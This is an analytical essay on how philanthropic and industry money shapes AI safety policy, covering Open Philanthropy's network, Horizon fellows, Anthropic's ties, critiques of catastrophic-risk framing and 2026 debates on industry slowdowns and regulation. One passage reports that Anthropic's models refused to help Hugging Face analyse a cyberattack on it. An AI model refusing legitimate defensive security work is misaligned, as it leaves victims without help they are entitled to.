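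Two ethics specialists objected anyway. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on issues where their funder has a policy interest, or draft laws that might benefit its backers. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, suspected that Horizon served to disguise the source of the money, and he wanted full disclosure.

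Zwetsloot replied that Horizon had no policy goals, did not send fellows to particular offices and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the foundation had taken no active part in selecting, training or placing the fellows. But Bordelon found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks". This weakens the claim about screening, though the document also said that Open Philanthropy valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

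None of this proved that a fellow had changed a bill. Heinrich's office said that senior staff always supervised its fellow, and Young's said that its fellow had little to do with AI. Blumenthal's would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan. But Open Philanthropy told applicants on a web page that they would help with "drafting legislation", so the programme's design made the conflict Stretton described possible.

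Computer scientists had a different complaint. Deborah Raji, of the University of California, Berkeley, feared that legislators preoccupied with extinction would neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the catastrophic scenarios "speculative science fiction" and said that the network's influence was mostly hidden. Levine said that many of Open Philanthropy's grantees in AI policy did not particularly share its concern about catastrophe. Jeffrey Hiday, RAND's spokesman, replied that analysts could and should discuss catastrophic and other risks at the same time. Venkatasubramanian answered that Congress might turn its attention to AI only once, even if analysts could study all the risks together.

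On 19 April 2023, in the best-documented episode, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations funded by the founder of eBay. He said he had already shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He described it as "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it and his name off the public internet. Open Philanthropy had given RAND $5.5 million that same month.

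Hiday confirmed the email. He said Alstott wanted the plan kept private because it was unfinished, that the grants had no bearing on RAND's recommendations, and that strict rules stopped any funder from influencing its analysis. The timing alone does not show that the grant paid for the proposal. But the claim that the plan was unfinished is hard to reconcile with its circulation to 40 congressional offices, since a plan ready for them was presumably ready for outside criticism.

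Raji thought licences would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic because few other companies could meet the conditions. Levine answered that rules for frontier models would impose costs on those same rich companies, while start-ups with less dangerous systems would be exempt. Both effects are possible, and the same is true of the exemption in Anthropic's June 2026 proposal. In 2023, though, the leading companies disagreed on licensing. Sam Altman of OpenAI urged Congress to adopt it, but Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in June that it "looks like picking winners".

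Open Philanthropy had extensive ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2016 Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, and the next year Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the foundation's grants on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board. In September 2023 Matheny joined the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that could choose some of its directors. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once shared a home with her brother Dario.

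Levine said that the OpenAI grant had paid for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Hiday said that Matheny had none either. Moskovitz did own a stake in Anthropic, and he promised to put all his returns from it into philanthropy. The promise is a response to the accusation that he wanted to enrich himself, but it also means his philanthropy gets more money when Anthropic does well.

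### What has changed since 2023

Congress did not pass the licensing law. The two formal links between Anthropic and the funder's network have ended. Matheny left the company's trust in December 2023, and Muehlhauser left its board in 2024. However, Karnofsky, the funder's co-founder, now works at Anthropic, where he led the February 2026 revision of its safety policy, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

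Open Philanthropy stopped supporting the Center for AI Safety in the month the investigation appeared. Its *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* records a last payment of $1.87 million, meant to cover about a year of operations. The centre has since found smaller donors, including OpenAI's nonprofit, which gave it $333,333 in 2024, according to Grantable's tax filing summary, *Center for AI Safety Inc*.

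Horizon grew, and in 2023 it received $11.8 million from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's own foundation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The article counted nine placements with congressional Republicans and six with Democrats. Horizon's profiles describe one fellow who supported export controls while at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who researched them at the Commerce Department. Many effective altruists favour such controls on advanced chips for China, as do many national security conservatives. Some fellows have also published essays arguing against heavy regulation of AI, so the fellows don't all favour the same policies.

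Skaggs's demand for disclosure is still hard to satisfy. The largest 2024 gifts to Horizon listed in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* are $7.5 million from National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both run donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that let a person recommend gifts without being named in public filings as the donor. A senator's office can therefore know that Horizon pays its fellow but not who originally gave the money.

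Horizon's defenders often compare it with older programmes that also place technical specialists in Congress. One of these, TechCongress, has put 130 fellows on Capitol Hill, 30 of whom went on to full-time jobs there, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). The comparison shows that paying for congressional fellows is ordinary. But Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* records that Horizon gave $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which runs another such programme, so these programmes are no longer entirely separate from Horizon.

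### Financial interest, shared belief and editorial control

The accusations in Politico's article and the replies to them often concerned different kinds of independence. Stretton worried that a funder or its associates might profit from the advice. Raji complained that the network was "so homogenous" in its ideology. RAND and CSET replied that their donors could not alter their work, but an organisation can have complete editorial control and still employ only people who agree with its donor.

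The Future of Life Institute has a good record on financial interest. It refuses money from AI companies and governments. Tallinn, one of its five directors, has money in Anthropic, but the institute says its conflict-of-interest policy applies to him as it does to the other directors. Coefficient's position is more mixed because of Moskovitz's stake.

Editorial control depends partly on whether the donor can stop paying. Buterin has no role in the institute's decisions and cannot withdraw the gift he has already made. That matters because the institute relies on very few sources of money. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements*, one donor provided 99% of its revenue in 2025, and $45.2 million of that revenue came from the Lightcone Foundation, a related charity whose board includes the institute's executive director. In effect, people close to the institute already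 control the money it depends on.

A grantee that needs renewal every year or two is more exposed to pressure from its funder, even if the funder never asks to see a draft. The Center for AI Safety's last grant shows that a large funder can leave. Coefficient Giving said in October 2025 that many of its best grantees wanted only a minority of their money from any one source. Horizon says it refuses donors who want particular policy outcomes, which protects its fellows from instructions, but it still has to raise money.

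Shared belief is the hardest of the three to police. Disclosure and recusal work on financial conflicts, but researchers can't recuse themselves from their own opinions. Open Philanthropy let Matheny, whom Politico described as a luminary of effective altruism, decide how to spend its gifts to RAND. A foundation that picks a like-minded person has less need to give orders. The foundation has never hidden that it hoped to affect policy. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists better-informed advice to governments as one purpose of its grants to CSET.

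In the same October 2025 post, Coefficient acknowledged that much of AI safety giving came from it, and asked other funders to correct its blind spots. New funders can do that only if they disagree with Coefficient, and many of those now arriving made their money at the AI companies.

### Donations from the companies' own employees

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer put the pledges at about $38 billion, using a Forbes estimate of the founders' holdings and the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. The pledges are not legally binding. A stock-market listing makes shares easier to sell. In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the planned listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets.

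In July 2026 the policy writer Anton Leicht warned in *The Flood* that this money could damage the cause it was meant to help. He argued that Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups, most with the same strategy, so new donors would either overfund them, causing suspicion and a backlash, or give nothing. He wanted donors to fund a wider range of organisations that could appeal to both parties and disagree with one another.

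His example was the Great American AI Act, a draft bill of nearly 300 pages by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have turned the strictest state rules on frontier AI into federal law and given CAISI more money. In exchange, it would have overridden many state AI laws, which companies had long wanted. Leading safety groups rejected the bargain. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to the Public First political network, ran advertisements against Trahan that attacked the override and left out the safety provisions.

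Leicht liked the draft but concedes it would probably have failed anyway. The episode partly supports the donors' defenders, since a leading safety group fought hard against something the industry wanted. But it also supports Leicht's complaint about narrowness, because a politician who cared about catastrophic risk and was willing to trade state laws for federal ones had little organised support from the safety movement.

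Leicht's concern about money from employees is chiefly political, but that money also blurs the distinction between donor funding and industry funding. Anthropic itself gave $20 million to Public First Action, and the political arm of Open Philanthropy has supported Americans for Responsible Innovation, according to Kindora's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*. Company and foundation money therefore already support the same network. An Anthropic engineer who gives to a think tank is a private individual and may sincerely want stricter rules, but the engineer's wealth still rises and falls with Anthropic's share price, and the think tank may be judging Anthropic's models.

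Anthropic's safety policy requires its outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations to the kinds of nonprofit that might do such reviews. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, claims that Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests and refused to fund her organisation for that reason. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and has less at stake in the companies' rivalry than others do. A funder can reject a group for many reasons, so Elmore's experience is weak evidence of favouritism. However, Coefficient is also seeking donations from the newly rich.

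The grantees have no common rule on accepting money from AI companies and their staff. METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and says it has usually been stricter in practice. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from the large laboratories. In March 2026 the Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from the laboratories' employees. Transformer, which collected this information, gets most of its money from Coefficient, and its publisher does not currently accept personal donations from staff at frontier AI companies.

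## The case that private money distorts the safety agenda

A think tank can refuse every gift from AI companies and their staff and still spend its time on the problems its donors care about. Two groups of critics who agree on little else believe private money has distorted the discussion of AI safety. Researchers in AI ethics and civil society groups say that funders have made safety a technical problem about future systems, which leaves out power, labour and discrimination. Open-source developers, smaller AI companies and opponents of regulation say that fear of catastrophe is being used to justify rules that would protect the leading companies. The first group wants governments to regulate AI companies more, while many in the second want less regulation.

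### Safety as a technical problem

The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, made the ethics critics' case in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in the journal Science. Lazar and Nelson (2023) observed that the big AI companies claimed to be investing heavily in safety research while they cut the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They thought the prevailing technical agenda could not answer the most important questions, and they called for a "sociotechnical" approach. Lazar's summary, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, explains this as studying an AI system's risks in the context of the social systems around it. For example, an engineer might test whether a model that screens job applicants follows the employer's instructions, while a sociotechnical study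 would also examine whether the instructions were fair and whether a rejected applicant could appeal. Lazar and Nelson wanted this approach for future systems as well as current ones, so their complaint is about method as much as timing.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, suggest how a narrow agenda could sustain itself. They describe people who worry about catastrophic risk as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They looked at web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. In their illustration, a computer science student joins a campus reading group, takes a job at an AI company because of what the group discussed, and goes on reading safety papers posted to the same forums. Money sped this up in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's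 Future Fund gave grants to many of the community's organisations. The fund dissolved after his exchange went bankrupt that year, but the community continued.

This describes how a set of ideas spreads and doesn't show that the ideas are wrong. Economists also recruit students, award prizes and read one another's papers. The community's habits would be harmful if they went without correction from outside, and some people close to it share that worry. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own institutions outside universities may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks.

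AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making, objects to the reasoning that puts extinction first. An expected-value calculation multiplies the probability of an outcome by its size. If an action has even a 1% chance of affecting an almost unlimited number of future people, the product will exceed any harm to people alive now. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) reply that the 1% is a collection of opinions about something that has never happened, unlike the frequency with which a coin lands heads. They also suspect that the method favours dangers with simple, direct causes. Human rights violations could weaken democracy until a society can no longer cooperate against any serious threat, which Müller and Spielkamp consider about as plausible a route to collapse as an AI system that escapes control. They admit that it would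 take empirical research to show how common this bias towards simple causes is.

Their argument is stronger against longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions, than against concern about catastrophe in general. A 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive is an expected loss of 80 million lives, without counting future generations. But the objection about false precision still applies. If the true probability were 0.01%, the expected loss would be 800,000 lives, and nobody has a reliable way to tell which probability is closer to the truth.

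Müller and Spielkamp also think catastrophic risk is a convenient subject for companies. Companies can worry about extinction in public at little cost, they argue, because their profits are safe if AI remains controllable and will hardly matter if it doesn't. This argument was more convincing before the summer of 2026. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face break-in by pausing some of its training, slowing other development and temporarily halting work on its next model. Those delays were expensive, although they were voluntary.

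The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argued in 2025 that concern about existential risk had often eclipsed the material harms of AI in policy fights, and that philanthropists' and governments' interest in that risk had drawn governments closer to the industry. Its evidence includes the American and British testing institutes, which relied on companies such as Scale AI and Anthropic for help with early work. AI Now also points to Sam Altman of OpenAI, who told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential". Within fifteen months his company was lobbying against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required documentation and reviews for a narrow class of the most advanced models. Anthropic first opposed the bill, then said that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

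AI Now is right that the companies were much more willing to discuss catastrophe than to accept a law about it. But SB 1047 also weakens the wider charge, because concern about catastrophe produced a bill that much of the industry fought. Others could still raise different concerns, as Vice President Kamala Harris did when she stressed the harms AI was already causing in a speech alongside the first AI safety summit in 2023. Researchers can test by experiment whether attention to extinction reduces attention to present harms, and some have.

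Part of the dispute is over what "AI safety" covers. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) define it as preventing or reducing harm from AI systems, which would include bias, misinformation and privacy, and they want each effort judged on its merits. Mike Solana, a vice president at the venture capital firm Founders Fund, had objected to such a broad definition a year earlier. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, he called it absurd to put the survival of civilisation in the same category as the diversity of people in generated pictures. A wider definition would give the ethics critics a claim on safety budgets, but it would not settle how large their share should be.

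### The Security Council session of September 2026

On 23 September 2026 the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired a UN Security Council meeting on AI and international security. Four outsiders briefed the members. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) lists them as Yoshua Bengio, Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face.

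A former OECD official complained in IPS Journal that Bengio was the only invited speaker from outside the industry. Apart from member states' representatives, no women and nobody from civil society or the Global South spoke. The former official suggested that the council could have invited Maria Ressa, the Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist who chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI with Bengio. The briefing also left out AI's effects on jobs and, in the former official's view, spent too long on how to fix the technology. The former official wanted the council to consider a proposal from Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries for compulsory risk assessments before release and an international agency to oversee frontier AI.

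The speakers asked mostly for technical and security measures. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, and Amodei proposed that all countries agree not to use AI to develop biological weapons. Bengio asked for a shared definition of AI incidents and a system for reporting them, but he also named the concentration of power as one of three main threats. The executives also wanted different things. Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Delangue argued for open-source models, which he said were more likely to help defenders against cyberattacks.

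The Security Council's mandate limited the agenda. A European diplomat told Reuters, in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*, that the aim was to examine loss of control over AI because it fell "squarely within the Security Council's mandate". Employment falls outside it, and the critic in IPS Journal accepts that the mandate prevented a fuller discussion. But the mandate did not require three of the four speakers to be company executives.

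The session is better evidence of how governments behave than of the influence of private money. Governments arranged the meeting and asked the companies to explain the danger, but not all of them deferred to the companies afterwards. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, and China's ambassador called for stronger regulation (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). The United States opposed a global regulator. Altman told the council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (Arab News, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*).

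### Fear of catastrophe as protection for incumbents

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large companies were creating fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source models. In the same month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of attempting regulatory capture. He thought Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him, were supplying arguments to people who wanted to ban open research.

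A law that required every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model could rule out open-source release, even if compliance cost nothing. Companies that run a model on their own computers can withdraw it or watch for misuse, but developers who publish its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot get the copies back. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that misuse is a serious risk, but warns in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) that restricting access for safety lets a handful of private companies decide who can work at the frontier.

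David Sacks has made the accusation most often. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him as saying in May 2025 that loss of control and mass unemployment were legitimate worries, but that Anthropic had exaggerated them far beyond the evidence. By October 2025 he was accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In July 2026 he objected to critics' calls to label Chinese open-source models as products of intellectual property theft. He said in *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) that American start-ups, including Thinking Machines and Cursor, had built on one of these models, and that the label would discourage others. Sacks had earlier seen merit in Hassabis's plan for a standards body like FINRA, but in August he called the idea a "DMV for AI", after the American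 offices where drivers queue for licences.

When Amodei proposed in September that the industry slow down, Sacks told him to go ahead. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), Sacks wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had a duopoly at the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He argued that they already had good reason to be careful, since they could face enormous product-liability claims if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack. He saw no need to suspend antitrust law or replace liability with an approval process.

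Sacks is right that one company can slow down without a waiver, as Anthropic did in November. But its rivals can then catch up, and a joint slowdown is legally risky. Holland & Knight warn that existing antitrust exemptions would only partly protect such a deal. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, using the companies' public statements as evidence of an agreement.

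The waiver has opponents across the political spectrum. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the liberal Washington Monthly. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Sacks and AI Now even agree on liability. AI Now objected to a California bill, SB 813, that would have let companies certify their models as safe and then use the certificate as a defence in court.

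In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published on 13 September, chief executive Aidan Gomez gave the most detailed version of the cartel charge. He wrote that AI needs guardrails and that the dispute is over who writes them. His first precedent is from 1975, when the Securities and Exchange Commission gave official status to three credit-rating firms without publishing criteria for how others might qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, paid by the companies whose bonds they graded, and they went on to give top ratings to securities backed by subprime mortgages. His second is from 1985, when European car manufacturers lobbied for an exemption from competition law. They argued that cars were so complex and safety-critical that manufacturers had to control who was qualified to sell and repair them.

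The rating agencies did their greatest damage by being too lenient, so their example supports strict public supervision at least as well as it supports opening the work to more than a few approved firms. Gomez's warning applies most directly to the private authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning, because it would set the qualifications for auditors. Publishing the criteria, letting any qualified firm apply, and stopping companies from choosing and paying their own auditors would avoid the SEC's two mistakes.

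Gomez does not share Sacks's general dislike of rules. Two days after his post, he told an investment summit in Toronto that the risks were real and that solutions would come from the public and government, in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). He is closer to AI Now on that point.

### What compliance costs do to small firms

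To illustrate the economic argument, suppose a safety law costs every developer $5 million a year in testing and paperwork. The table shows that cost as a share of revenue, first if every firm has to comply and then if only firms with revenue above $500 million do.

| Annual revenue | Cost if every firm complies | Cost with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% | 0 |
| $240 million | 2.1% | 0 |
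| $600 million | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Without a threshold, the smallest firm bears 500 times the burden of the largest, relative to its revenue, which could easily put it out of business. The threshold removes this gap but leaves a smaller one between larger firms, since the firm with $600 million in revenue still pays a share about 17 times that of the largest.

The $240 million in the table is Cohere's annual recurring revenue, according to BetaKit's *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst wants to build more Canadian, less Silicon Valley-centric*. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would exempt a company of that size unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* predicts that regulation will "strangle new companies in the cradle", but it does not estimate the cost or address this exemption.

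Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. A start-up with few customers could train a model good at designing pathogens, and a revenue threshold would exempt it from testing. Hassabis's plan avoids this by basing the threshold on the model's capabilities, but then the start-up might face the 25% bill again. A testing body could instead charge in proportion to revenue. At 0.05%, the firm with $10 billion would still pay $5 million and the firm with $20 million would pay $10,000, although a lower fee would not compensate a small company for a long wait before release.

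The American Conservative makes a better argument, which no threshold exempting small firms can answer. Frontier companies spend heavily because they fear falling behind, and a joint slowdown would let them all cut spending without that fear. The article compares this to a plan that Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, promoted during the Great Depression. Swope wanted trade associations to keep prices up, and his plan would have covered only firms with at least 50 employees, so an exemption for small firms can coexist with a cartel of large ones. This is a reason for public officials to supervise any agreement on pace and make sure it covers safety and not prices.

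### The Stanford Review's claim of a coordinated campaign

In 2023, critics quoted in Politico complained about effective altruists' funding and influence in Congress. In October 2026 The Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, alleged that effective altruists had made "a premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. It claimed that they had used the Hugging Face break-in, the employees' July letter and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic as parts of one campaign.

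Some of the ties it lists are well documented. The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, credited two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, with organisational support. Encode discloses that its funders include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced AI bills two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and Anthropic ranks among the top contributors to both men's campaigns.

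The Review also established that the Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he announced his departure on X. His account there was less than a week old and had no followers. Encode's general counsel and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo were among the first three people to repost him. *Pirate Wires' Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) adds that DEY, a public relations firm that represents many prominent people in AI safety, was booking his interviews, although he had said he was not working with any third-party organisation. The article relies on unnamed sources. If it is correct, Coxon misled the public about the help he had, and Sacks was partly right to suggest that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

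Other links are weak, and at least one is wrong. The Review says that Jaan Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute, but he is one of its five directors. It connects Page Hedley of Guidelight to Bankman-Fried because Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from the Future Fund. Hedley worked at Longview from 2024 to 2025, well after the fund collapsed. Much of the rest concerns accounts on an effective altruism forum, shared houses and past romantic relationships.

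The article cites no message, planning document or witness to show that these people agreed on a campaign. The ties between them don't show it either, because they would exist anyway. If nine in ten organisations working on catastrophic risk had some link to effective altruism, there would be a 73% chance that any three picked at random all had one, even if they had never planned anything together. Ahmed and colleagues give good reasons to expect a high proportion, since the community shares its forums, career advice and funders.

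The timing also has an ordinary explanation, because an alarming incident in July gave many people who already wanted a slowdown a reason to speak, and Coxon cited it himself. An interview that appears minutes before an announcement suggests planning, but only between Coxon, a newspaper and perhaps a publicist, not Amodei or the members of Congress. Obernolte fits the theory particularly poorly, since leading safety groups had rejected the AI bill he drafted with Lori Trahan earlier in the year.

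Money can shape the agenda without any secret plan. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, notes that Dustin Moskovitz's philanthropy helps fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has placed fellows at the Guardian and Fast Company and offers newsrooms grants of $50,000 to $500,000 or more. A funder can increase reporting on AI this way without seeing any of the articles. The support is public, so readers can at least take it into account.

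### The critics' own interests and the employees who resign

Many people who accuse the safety movement of serving private interests have private interests of their own. LeCun worked for Meta when it was giving away its models to compete with OpenAI and Google. Ng runs a fund that builds AI start-ups, and Sacks is a venture capitalist. Cohere competes with the American laboratories by selling smaller, customised models to businesses, and the Canadian government wants to make it a national champion. Solana, who opposed the wider definition of safety, also writes Pirate Wires, the newsletter that investigated Coxon. The civil society groups have less commercial interest in the outcome, but AI Now and AlgorithmWatch also depend on foundation grants.

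The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replies differently to people who think the warnings are marketing. He says AI companies discourage current staff from talking about existential risk, mainly through cultural pressure and sometimes by withholding permission, and that the most worried employees often feel they must resign to speak. A company that wanted to spread fear would presumably do the opposite. Robert O'Callahan, for example, recently left Google because his team was designing chips that would make AI faster and cheaper. Coxon gave up unvested stock options, according to Kim in *Everyone wants to slow AI down*, and Financial Express' *Who will put on the brakes first?* also reports that he lost equity.

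Resignations are good evidence that these people are sincere, but weaker evidence about the companies. More than 1,000 employees signed the July letter while still in their jobs, and Anthropic's own head of alignment science publicly agreed with Coxon, so the pressure to keep quiet cannot be very strong everywhere. An employee can also be sincere while the employer profits from the regulation that follows. The American Conservative compares this to the alliance of "bootleggers and Baptists", a phrase from the economics of regulation. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported the ban because it brought them customers.

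A funder's motive cannot settle whether advanced AI is dangerous, just as the bootleggers' profits did not determine whether alcohol was harmful, but it is a good reason to discount claims that outsiders cannot check. Companies control most of the evidence about their unreleased models, so their interests matter a lot when they describe what those models can do. The Hugging Face break-in is easier to judge because the victim also gave its account. The American Conservative reports that Hugging Face could not use Anthropic's models to analyse the attack, since their safeguards blocked cybersecurity work, so it used GLM, an open-source model. Delangue came away more committed to open-source AI and Amodei more committed to slowing frontier AI development, but both told the Security Council that the danger was real.

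## The case for leadership by governments or independent scientists

People who distrust both the AI companies and the donors mostly want either governments or independent scientists to lead. Some prefer governments because a government can order a company to disclose what it knows about its models and punish it for refusing. Others trust independent scientists more because they can describe the risks without trying to sell a model or win an election.

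### What only a government can do

A few days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Senator Sanders told an AI safety event in Washington that the world needed "binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry", CNA reported. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, has made a similar case in several articles. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026), he considered how to make the laboratories' decisions serve the public interest. In October, he objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the White House accord left the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

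Wheeler had set out the reasoning two years earlier with Blair Levin, in Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety*. Without enforceable standards that apply to everyone, they argued, some firms will cut corners for profit and leave the rest of society to bear the consequences of unsafe products. Hassabis starts from the same race among firms but proposes a body that the industry funds. The two approaches differ most in how they can deal with a company that refuses to take part. A private body can expel the company, which may not matter to it, while a regulator can fine it or take its product off the market.

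*Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, a Common Dreams commentary on Anthropic's share sale, bases its argument on company law. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, a privilege the state grants on the assumption that somebody can pay for the harm a firm does, through insurance, bonds or a compensation fund. This works tolerably well for an explosion at a chemical plant but fails for a catastrophe, so the commentary calls for licences, independent testing before deployment and a legal power to halt dangerous work.

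Suppose a company worth $2 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the owners can lose at most $2 trillion, so their expected loss is $20 billion. They therefore have a fifth of the incentive they should have to prevent the accident, and less if it would kill the people who would sue. David Sacks's claim that liability already makes the leading companies careful is thus weakest for the largest risks.

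Governments may not need new laws to deal with smaller harms. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, thinks the companies' executives write as if no existing laws applied to them. In *Slippery slop*, she cites product liability, negligence and consumer protection law, and says enforcers should already be holding executives accountable for the Hugging Face break-in. She also wants Congress to consider compulsory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest AI companies. She uses Meta as a warning about self-regulation. The company began overseeing its own behaviour around 2018, and jury trials later revealed that it was concealing evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers.

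Defenders of public leadership also appeal to democracy. *Of course the government should regulate AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Altman told Politico the world should accept "some bad things happening" in exchange for the benefits of AI. He may be right, as people accept road deaths in exchange for cars. But he was proposing this trade on behalf of people who never chose him and cannot vote him out, as they could a minister, if he gets the balance wrong.

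### Public demand for rules

Most Americans want the government to act on AI. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats were concerned about the pace, compared with about half of Republicans. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and roughly as many wanted it to protect workers. Only about half gave the same importance to promoting innovation.

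The same poll shows little trust in the people who would do the regulating. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and few respondents thought either party would handle it better. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports on an earlier survey, from December 2025, that asked 1,001 registered voters who should oversee the technology. The technology industry was chosen by 28%, state governments by 26%, Congress by 24% and the president by 11%. A 61% majority therefore chose some part of government, but they were split over which part, and none of the three had more support than the industry.

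People can want AI regulated without trusting whoever would regulate it. A voter who thinks the companies are reckless and Congress is incompetent can want strict rules but expect bad ones. People can also easily call human control "very important" when the question mentions no trade-offs. In September 2026, Americans polled in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) doubted that companies would manage AI responsibly on their own, but still wanted companies and government to share the job. The polls are good evidence against leaving the matter to industry, but much weaker evidence for any particular regulator.

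### The 21-country statement

On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement on frontier AI. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. By the next day, when the Dutch government published the statement, 21 countries had joined, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said countries should act together because the risks cross borders (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*).

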